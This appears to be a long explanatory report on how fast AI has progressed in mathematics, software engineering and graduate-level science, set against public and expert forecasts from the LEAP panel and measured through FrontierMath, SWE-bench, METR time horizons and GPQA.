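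The benchmark is marked very differently from the olympiad. A model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often a whole number, and a program compares it with the stored answer. The model gets one point or none, and nobody reads a proof. The problems are meant to keep the chance of a correct guess below 1%, but a model can still calculate the right answer without understanding why it is right.

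In the summer of 2025, LEAP's panelists, who knew that the best model had scored 19% that April, forecast the best score that AI would reach on Tiers 1 to 3. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the median forecast for the end of 2030 was 50% among the public and 75% among the experts. LEAP defines saturation as a score of at least 90%, which 6% of the public and 23% of the experts expected. These percentages are shares of people, not probabilities, and someone whose central forecast was 60% may well have thought 90% was possible.

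The best score reached 40.7% by the end of 2025. In under nine months, AI had gained about 22 of the 31 points that the typical lay panelist expected it to gain by the end of 2030.

Scores on Tier 4 rose even faster. The best was about 5% in July 2025 and 13% that autumn. In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6% for the model, or 40 of the 41 private problems; the other two of the tier's 43 remaining problems are public. Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) recounts that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated at about the same time, because GPT-6 Astra had solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, the mathematician who set that problem, commented that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while this solution was close to his own.

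Specialists had also expected AI to take longer to solve these problems. In 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao thought AI might not solve the hardest of the original problems for several years. Epoch AI once warned on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some Tier 4 problems for decades.

### Has the panel's criterion been met?

The September announcement does not settle LEAP's question, which excludes Tier 4. The question's rules also require a score on the problems as they stood in April 2025, and Epoch AI has since rewritten many of them. If the benchmark changes, the Forecasting Research Institute will pay for a test on the original version, or decide the question itself if that is impossible.

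A system that solves 40 of 41 Tier 4 problems would very probably score above 90% on the corrected Tiers 1 to 3. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* found in October 2025 that models had solved a larger share of the lower tiers than of the higher ones. On any ordinary reading, AI has probably done what 94% of the lay panelists did not expect by the end of 2030, with four years to spare. But the exact criterion concerns a different set of problems, so a high score on Tier 4 cannot meet it.

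It may even be impossible to meet as written. In October 2025 Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and allowed for 10% to be safe. An audit then found errors in 42%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 corrections and 5 deletions among the original 300 problems. If every one of those errors had made the stored answer wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored

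(300 − 128) / 300 ≈ 57%

on the original version. Some errors were probably less serious, so the real ceiling was higher, but wrong answers to just 31 problems would be enough to put 90% out of reach. This also affects how to judge the public's forecast of 50%. It was too low as a forecast of AI's ability, yet it may turn out to be less far off as a forecast of the score on the original test.

OpenAI's scores also call for caution because, as Epoch AI disclosed, the company funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, including 28 of the 48 private problems in the first version of Tier 4. That access could account for part of the four-problem gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on the revised Tier 4, but not for the rise from 5%, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87.8% (36 of 41 problems) without it in OpenAI's own comparison.

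### From contest problems to open ones

Olympiad problems are written for school students, and contestants can solve them with known techniques. FrontierMath's problems are far harder, but somebody knew each answer in advance. A language model has also read much more mathematics than any student, so it may recognise a connection that the problem's setters did not expect. Epoch AI noticed models linking one problem from the 2025 US olympiad to Gabriel graphs, a geometry topic few contestants would know, although the link did not help the models solve it. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that high scores are evidence of wide reading and careful execution, but only weak evidence that models can find new mathematics.

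Unsolved problems are a better test of that, and in 2026 AI solved many. In July 2025 the South China Morning Post's *Google and OpenAI’s AI models win milestone gold at International Mathematical Olympiad* cited an expert who thought AI would be used on unsolved research problems within a year. In May 2026 an OpenAI system disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a function built from polynomials can be reversed. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. On 20 November the mathematicians Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, announced a stronger result.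 Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes it as overshadowed by Alpöge's other announcement that day.

Working with Claude, Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which states that all the "nontrivial" zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2 and limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spaced. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checking programs, and two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day, as MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports. Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Sceptics are still right that known techniques can go a long way. In October an OpenAI model had proved a weaker result,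 that no zero has real part above 7/8, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. If so, known techniques were enough to make progress on a problem on which mathematicians had been stuck for more than a century, and relying on them does not much limit what AI can do.

Announced successes don't show how often AI solves open problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom repeat Tao's complaint that companies announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the cost and the amount of human guidance. OpenAI's October release included papers on 372 open problems, 63% of which OpenAI counted as fully solved. Leech and colleagues add that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, which makes the rate of full solutions about 6%. Adamczewski and Bloom ran a controlled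 test on 68 open problems from the list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Bloom chose for difficulty and interest. Each model had a budget of $300 per problem and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

AI systems do much better on research problems that mathematicians have already solved and that are not famously difficult. In October 2026 First Proof (2026) gave five systems 24 hours to solve ten such problems, each with a known solution of at most 12 pages. Thirty experts marked the anonymised answers. GPT-6 Astra answered 7 correctly for $36 in total, and a more elaborate system that used the same model answered 9 for $1,888. The experts thought only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions cited earlier work adequately, and found the writing generally weak. Mathematicians may therefore be right to call these systems unreliable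 on open problems or poor at explaining themselves, but it is wrong to think they can only do school mathematics.

### News coverage and public awareness

Lay people had many chances to hear about these results. In July 2025, a Reuters story about the gold-level scores ran in Hong Kong and in Malaysia, where The Star published it as *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* (2025). Dawn, in Pakistan, also covered the scores. A year later, the perfect scores made the news in the Philippines and India. La Nación covered them in Paraguay in *La IA obtuvo por primera vez la máxima calificación en Olimpiada* (2026), and the public broadcaster LRT covered them in Lithuania in *Dirbtinis intelektas pasiekė 100 proc. rezultatą prestižinėje matematikos olimpiadoje* (2026).

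The coverage was less good at conveying what had changed. Reuters wrote that Google and OpenAI said their models had "won gold medals", although neither was a contestant. It also called the result a breakthrough in a contest for high-school students, which readers unfamiliar with the contest could take as modest progress. The headline of NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* could be read the same way, and the summary beneath it dates the perfect score to the 2024 olympiad, two years too early. Readers relying on that summary could not tell that AI went from a silver-level score in 2024 to full marks in 2026.

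Reports on the Riemann hypothesis were harder to mistake for school news. The political website Hot Air covered the announcement the same day in Sexton's *Mathematician Claims to Have Solved the Riemann Hypothesis With AI Help* (2026), and Euronews followed three days later with *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026). Some outlets remained cautious even after the independent checks. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) kept the "may" and stressed that humans cannot read the proof. That is true in practice, since Alpöge tried to produce a readable version and gave up at more than 250,000 pages, according to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026). Even mathematicians therefore have to trust the checking software, and lay readers have to rely on experts' confidence in it.

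People may not have read the stories, remembered them or changed their minds because of them, and LEAP provides weak evidence that they did not. Its lay members forecast FrontierMath scores in the same summer as the 2025 gold-level results, and half of them expected the best score to be 50% or less at the end of 2030. Some may have answered before the news broke, and members were not asked whether they had seen it.

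The evidence that mathematicians noticed AI's progress is much clearer. The number of preprints that acknowledge AI use has risen, and 6% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research, according to Epoch AI. Mathematicians can try a model on a problem they already understand and judge the answer themselves, which very few newspaper readers can do.

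## Software engineering

In 2023, most Americans already expected AI to catch up with professional programmers, so the main question about software is how well people judge the timing. Timing is easier to study in software than in the other areas because researchers have tested AI on software tasks of known length, and a panel that includes lay people has forecast the results.

### How SWE-bench works

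For most of 2024 and 2025, AI companies reported their progress in programming as scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark that researchers at Princeton University and the University of Chicago released in October 2023. The researchers built it from the public records of 12 open-source Python projects. Users who find a bug in one of these projects describe it in a public report called an issue. A programmer later submits a change that fixes the bug, usually with tests, short programs that check whether the code behaves as it should.

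The researchers collected 2,294 of these repairs and restored each project's code to its state just before the repair. A model receives the issue and the repository and must write its own repair without seeing the tests. A program then runs two groups of tests on the result. Tests in the first group failed before the human repair and passed after it, so they check whether the model has fixed the fault. Tests in the second group passed both before and after, so they catch repairs that break something else. The model solves the task only if every test passes.

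Suppose a user reports that a calendar library crashes when it adds a year to 29 February. The model has to find the responsible function among hundreds of files, decide what the right answer is, and change the code. The hidden tests might add a year to 29 February 2024 and check that ordinary dates still work, but they would not check whether another programmer could understand the repair.

In 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved about 2% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a programming benchmark. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that professional programmers had screened for clear descriptions and fair tests, and its GPT-4o model solved 33% of them. The best score on this subset reached 71.7% at the end of 2024, 80.9% a year later, and about 94% in April 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Part of the rise from 2% comes from the switch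 to this subset, which is easier than the full benchmark.

### Why SWE-bench Verified lost its value

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Its staff had re-examined 138 tasks that the o3 model often failed, and found serious flaws in about 59% of them. Some tests rejected correct repairs, for example because they required a function name that the issue never mentioned. That makes about 82 flawed tasks out of 500, so a perfect programmer who knew only what the issue said might score no more than about

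(500 − 82) / 500 ≈ 84%

OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original repairs from memory, which is possible because the projects are public. Scores above 84% are hard to interpret because a model's output may have happened to match what a flawed test required, or its training data may have included the answer.

A code change can pass every test and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, for poor code quality or for breaking the project's conventions.

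Epoch AI now combines several software benchmarks into an index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports index scores of 167 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 164 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Such an index can rank models after individual benchmarks saturate, but few people outside the field could say what a three-point difference means.

### How METR derives a time horizon

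METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures them in a more familiar unit, the time a task takes a human expert. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that it uses this unit because AI agents often seem to have the knowledge for each step of a job but fail to string many steps together, and because human working time was a good predictor of whether a model would succeed.

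*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the suite of 228 tasks that METR used until May 2026. METR first measured how long the tasks took people. It hired skilled professionals, who typically made about four attempts at each task between them, and took the geometric mean of the successful times. For two successful attempts, that is the square root of the product of the times, so one hour and four hours give √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR could not get enough valid times and used an expert's estimate instead.

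METR then runs each model several times on each task, and a program marks every run as a success or a failure. Finally, it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards 0% on very long ones:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the human time in minutes, p is the model's chance of success, and α and β are the two numbers that make the curve fit the results best. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. It equals 0 when p is 50% and about 1.39 when p is 80%. Every doubling of t lowers it by β, so the curve treats the step from one hour to two as equal to the step from four hours to eight. Solving for t at each success rate gives the two horizons:

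- 50% horizon = 2^(α / β)
- 80% horizon = 2^((α − 1.39) / β)

For example, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5 of 137 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These differ by a factor of about 5.5, or 2.45 doublings, so β is 1.39 / 2.45, or about 0.57. Multiplying β by log₂(137) gives an α of about 4.05. On this curve, GPT-5's predicted success rate is 66% for one-hour tasks and 26% for eight-hour tasks.

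People often misread these figures. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel.

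METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people who are new to the project, such as freelancers. Someone who already knows the code would often be faster, so a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an established employee does in a day.

### How fast horizons have grown

The 50% time horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and four minutes for GPT-4 (2023). By the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 4 hours 50 minutes, a figure METR's David Rein explains in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). The doubling time had also shortened. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put it at roughly 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first eight months of 2025.

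Models then became too capable for the tasks to measure well. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks had taken human contractors eight hours or less. In March, after correcting a mistake in its calculations, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

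On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements using much longer tasks. Presenting them in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3 times if it doubled every seven months.

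Both figures are less certain than METR's earlier ones because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. METR would need to time several people on each task, and few people will spend a week on a test task.

### Tasks that need judgment

The November update also included tasks that a program can't score. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

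However, the designs are improving. METR rated those of newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This seems to conflict with the finding that none was useful, unless a design can be reasonably good but not worth building. METR has too few judgment tasks to estimate how fast models are improving at them, so nobody can yet say whether models are months or many years behind people.

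The results fit what training on checkable tasks would produce. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up in the same way.

### Forecasts for eight-hour tasks

In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked the three groups on the LEAP panel to forecast METR's measurements. They forecast the longest 80% horizon any model would reach by the end of 2026, and the year a model would first succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. When the survey opened, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours.

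| Group | Median for the end of 2026 | Median year for eight hours | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | About 7 years |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | About 3 years |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | About 15 months |

The last column treats each group's two medians as points on one steady trend and takes the middle of the forecast year. This is a simplification, since the two medians may come from different people. The gap between the groups clearly comes from the later years. The public's forecast for the end of 2026 was almost the same as the experts', but the public expected progress to nearly stop after that. Even the superforecasters' medians imply growth at less than half the long-run pace.

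Most of the AI progress that survey respondents forecast for 2026 happened almost immediately. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That was just above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and less than half an hour below the median forecasts of the experts and superforecasters.

Several estimates suggest that AI has since reached an 80% horizon of eight hours, or is very close to it. Going from 3 hours 6 minutes to eight hours takes 1.4 doublings, or about five months at METR's latest rate, which points to October 2026. GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of a 40-hour working week, so if its curve has the same slope as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon is 40 / 5.5, or about 7 hours. The writer Ramez Naam's extrapolations from Epoch AI's general capabilities index come to 6 to 9 hours for particular OpenAI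 and Google models, and 27 hours for the best models available on 1 September.

None of these is a direct measurement, and the first two assume that results on the new and old suites are comparable. But the exact year makes little difference to the public's lag, which is 11 years if AI reached the level in 2026 and 10 if it takes until 2027. For the same two dates, the lag is 4 or 3 years for the experts and 2 years or 1 for the superforecasters.

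### Misjudgments inside the field

People who study AI professionally have also underestimated its progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster of AI progress who now works at METR, predicted that the best 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a middle 60% range of about 15 to 40 hours. The best model measured at the time had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra had extrapolated the trend since 2019, which gave somewhat under 20 hours, and added a little for recent acceleration.

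Seven weeks later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called this forecast much too conservative. METR estimated that 19 software tasks in its suite would take a person more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns code into machine instructions) from unusually precise specifications. Cotra's new guess for the end of 2026 was over 100 hours. A working week is at the top of Cotra's January range, so the first forecast was probably too low, but the second may be too high.

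Cotra also questioned whether horizons mean much beyond a few weeks. Several people can't usefully share the job of debugging one failing test, but a project that takes months consists largely of smaller jobs. An agent that reliably finishes 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on projects of almost any size, if other agents divided up the work and kept good records. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't work completely, because people on a long project also rely on a shared understanding of the whole project.

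Other insiders have overestimated progress. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had seen reasonably strong arguments that models might reach a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025, when GPT-5 reached just over two. According to a commenter on tdo's page, the scenario *AI 2027*, which several forecasters published in April 2025, predicted a best SWE-bench score of 85% by the end of that August, and the actual score was 75%. Experts have predicted both too much and too little progress, while the public's long-range forecast for software tasks was much too late.

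### Statistical checks on the measure

Nguyen and Fithian tested METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced log₂(t) in the formula with a flexible curve fitted to the results of 26 models. The curve was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, so tasks that take a person 5 minutes were about as hard for the models as tasks that take 25 minutes.

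A rise from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. Some of the apparent progress after GPT-4, which had a horizon of four minutes, was probably of this easier kind. Nguyen and Fithian's curve beat METR's on all 12 of their scores for predicting results on tasks that were not used to fit it. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and recent models are well past the flat stretch. But they warn that there may be other flat or steep stretches among tasks longer than about 30 hours, the longest in the suite.

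*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans. METR treats each estimate as exact, although it often rests on a few attempts and leaves out people who failed. Counting the failures increases the estimated human times, which raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation.

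An error by a factor of 2.3 could turn a 40-hour horizon into one of 17 hours. That is only 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months of progress at the latest rate. Errors of that size can't explain a decade's lag. ErnestScribbler identifies one bias that could alter the doubling time itself. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger programmers, those tasks would look shorter than they should. Testing for this requires data that METR has not released.

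### Agents at work in AI companies

The statistical checks do not show whether METR's tasks resemble real work. AI companies have begun to publish data on this from their own staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

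*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) found that nearly everyone at OpenAI used Codex, the company's coding agent. The median researcher there generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. Among individual users outside the company, the share who had asked Codex at least once for a task of more than eight hours rose almost tenfold in the first half of 2026. These figures measure requests and the amount of text produced, which are weaker evidence than a record of finished work.

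On 18 November, OpenAI published a second post with the main title *Research acceleration* (2026), which included success rates. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of training-run monitoring jobs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. Because these kinds of work differ so much, an average success rate across them is a poor guide to any one kind.

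*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these data and similar figures from Google with METR's. Naam estimates that the horizon on real work at 80% success is about 16 minutes in OpenAI and 9 minutes in Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, and Naam argues that the gap has been widening since June. Naam attributes the gap to benchmark designers choosing tasks that a program can mark, which leaves out most of the mess of real work.

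METR has made much the same point about its own tasks, finding that agents did worse on messier tasks and that their success dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how large the gap is and whether it will last.

Naam's choice of an 80% success rate makes the gap look larger. Agents completed nearly half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, so their 50% horizon on that work is probably in that range. A working week is 10 to 20 times as long, which is a large gap but well short of 33 times.

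Naam also lists three objections from readers: that Epoch AI's index may be the wrong basis for the extrapolation, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some real tasks are impossible. The last could matter a great deal. If nobody could complete 15% of employees' requests, perhaps because a file was missing, a model would have to succeed at 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. On GPT-5's curve, that would cut the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to under 5, while the 50% horizon would fall only from 137 minutes to about 90. METR removes the impossible tasks it finds in its suite, but requests in a real workplace would still include them.

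Evidence from Anthropic points to a much larger effect on research. METR examined the company's internal data and concluded in November 2026 that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic redacted much of the supporting evidence, a decision to which Naam strongly objects.

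An agent that often fails can still save time. If a person needs c minutes to instruct the agent and check its work, the agent succeeds with probability p, and the person has to do the whole task in t minutes after a failure, the expected time is

c + (1 − p) × t

If a task takes three hours without the agent, the agent succeeds 46% of the time, and instructing and checking it take 20 minutes, using the agent reduces the average time from 180 minutes to about 117. If instructing and checking take more than 83 minutes, using the agent takes longer on average than working without it.

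### The trial with experienced developers

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial to test whether AI saves programmers time. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. The programmers expected AI to shorten their work by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened it by 20%.

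The programmers thought AI was saving them time, but their tasks took 19% longer with it. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports this finding alongside the rapid growth in time horizons. In this case, expectations exceeded measured progress, and using the tools every day did not correct the programmers' impression.

The two findings are compatible. The models of early 2025 had 50% horizons of roughly an hour, and the tasks in the trial took about two hours, so frequent failures were unsurprising. The programmers also knew their code well enough to do the work quickly themselves, which lowers t in the formula. Their projects had strict standards, which raises c. A newcomer to the same code might well have saved time with the same tools.

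METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with more programmers and newer models, and published the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited programmers took about 4% less time. Both intervals included zero, so on these results alone, AI might have saved no time.

However, many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those in the study told METR that they had held back some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without it. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so METR concluded that the true time saving was likely larger than measured and that it needed a different method. METR has explored estimating time savings from the transcripts of coding agents, but this gives up the random assignment that made the first trial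 convincing.

### Where a sceptical lay person is right

Members of the public who doubt that AI can do a programmer's whole job have good evidence from late 2026. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its capabilities index. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long criticised AI benchmarks, told MIT Technology Review that the weak results on METR's open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

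Sceptics are also right to discount enthusiastic reports from people who use AI at work, at least when those reports estimate time saved. The first METR trial is strong evidence for this, although it covered only 16 people and tools that developers have since replaced.

The belief that AI can write only short pieces of code, or is a decade away from doing day-long tasks, is much harder to defend. The panel's question was about the tasks in METR's suite, and the public's median of 2037 is far too late for those. Some lay panelists may have pictured an ordinary day at a software company instead. In that case, the 80% horizon would have to rise from about 16 minutes to eight hours, or 4.9 doublings, which would take about a year and a half at METR's latest rate. The public would be right about 2037 only if horizons on real work doubled about every two years, and the company data that Naam uses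 cover too few months to rule that out.

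## Graduate-level science questions

A lay person can test an AI-written program by running it, but only someone who knows the subject can check an answer about reaction mechanisms or quantum states. On the best-known test of graduate-level science questions, leading models overtook human specialists between late 2024 and the spring of 2025, and by October 2026 the best score was about 96%.

### How GPQA works

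David Rein and colleagues published the Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A benchmark (GPQA) in 2023. It has 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four possible answers. "Google-proof" means that a clever person from outside the field should not be able to find the answer by searching the web.

Specialists who held or were studying for a PhD wrote the questions. Two other specialists in the same field then answered each one, and three skilled people from other fields tried it with unrestricted web access. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the specialists got 65% right, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they recognised in retrospect, while the non-specialists got 34% right and spent an average of more than 30 minutes per question. Blind guessing would have scored 25%.

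AI companies usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of 198 questions. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a results page from a company that tests AI models, the subset contains the questions that the specialists answered correctly but at most one of the three non-specialists did. The specialists' agreement suggests that each question has a right answer, and the non-specialists' failure suggests that the answer is hard to look up.

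The human baseline for Diamond is less clear than most comparisons suggest. *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, from Artificial Analysis, another testing company, lists the specialists' 65% beside the Diamond scores, but that figure comes from the full set. LabIndex, a website that collects benchmark results, gives 81.3% for specialists on Diamond. If both specialists had answered every Diamond question correctly, their score would be 100%, so the selection must have allowed some exceptions. Choosing questions that specialists got right also inflates their score, and a new group might score lower.

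### Why an outsider can't mark the answers

In one of the example questions that Vals AI reprints, a chemist leaving a laboratory complains that "my compounds are on top of each other". The test-taker must choose whether the chemist most likely means that the compounds have similar polarities, have similar boiling points, are weakly bonding to each other, or rotate polarised light by similar amounts.

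The first is correct. To see what is in a mixture, a chemist puts a drop of it near the bottom of a coated plate and stands the plate in a solvent, which climbs the plate and carries the compounds with it. Each compound has a value

Rf = distance the compound moves / distance the solvent moves

If the solvent climbs 10 cm and two compounds each climb 3 cm, both have an Rf of 0.3 and their spots overlap. Compounds of similar polarity tend to have similar Rf values.

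A wrong answer can sound just as plausible. Chemists often separate liquids by distillation, and two liquids with similar boiling points tend to come off together, so "on top of each other" could well mean that the distillation failed. The facts about distillation are true, so a reader has to know how chemists talk about their plates to reject this explanation.

Outsiders therefore struggle to check a chatbot's answers to questions they can't look up. If a model improves from 50% to 95% on these questions, most users will see a fluent explanation both before and after. Scientists have the same difficulty outside their own fields. However, Rein and colleagues tested whether outsiders could answer the questions, not whether they could judge a chatbot's explanation, which may be easier.

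*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) took the GPQA benchmark's official answers as correct for its main comparison because non-specialists could not reliably judge them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) does not reproduce or paraphrase any of the questions, to avoid leaking them into training data. This caution protects the benchmark, but it leaves lay readers with few examples of what the models can now answer.

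### Scores from 2023 to 2026

With four options, a raw score overstates what a model knows. Suppose it knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest. Then

score = k + (1 − k) / 4, so k = (score − 25%) / 75%

| Who or what | Date | Raw score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled non-specialists (full set) | 2023 | 34% | 12% |
| Specialists (full set) | 2023 | 65% | 53% |
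| Specialists (Diamond) | 2023 | 81% | 75% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 39% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 50% | 34% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 73% | 64% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 84% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 92% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 95% | 94% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 96% | 95% |

All the model scores are for Diamond. Vals AI ran the tests from GPT-4o to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Epoch AI ran the last one, and LLM Reference's *GPQA* lists the result. OpenAI's o1 exceeded the specialists' score on the full set, and o3 exceeded their score on Diamond less than 18 months after GPQA came out.

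The correction changes low scores most. After it is applied, skilled people from outside the field, with half an hour and access to the web, answered only about one question in eight without guessing. The formula slightly overstates the score of anyone who can rule out two options, because guesses between the remaining two succeed half the time.

Early progress barely showed on this test. Epoch AI found that most models trained with fewer than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations scored close to 25%, and some scored lower because they handled the question format incorrectly. Above 10²⁴ operations, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 12 percentage points.

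The test can no longer separate the best models. One Diamond question is worth half a point, and the statistical uncertainty of a 96% score on 198 questions is

√(0.96 × 0.04 / 198) ≈ 1.4 points

In Epoch AI's tests on GPQA Diamond, Gemini 4 Argon leads GPT-6 Astra by 0.6 points, or about one question. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called GPQA "clearly saturated" in May. In September, Vals AI archived its GPQA results, and Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from the index it uses to rank models.

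Users do not always get the performance a published score implies. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that block some biology and chemistry questions, and an optional setting passes these to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93% on Diamond with this setting, but 56% if refusals counted as failures. Users lose little with the setting on, since Opus 4.8 scores 92% by itself. Someone who saw only the refusals could easily conclude that the model was bad at science.

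### Humanity's Last Exam

As scores on GPQA rose, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI organised a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote its 2,500 questions, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* paper that describes the test. About 41% of the questions are mathematics, and 27% are biology, medicine, physics or chemistry. One question is about how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports.

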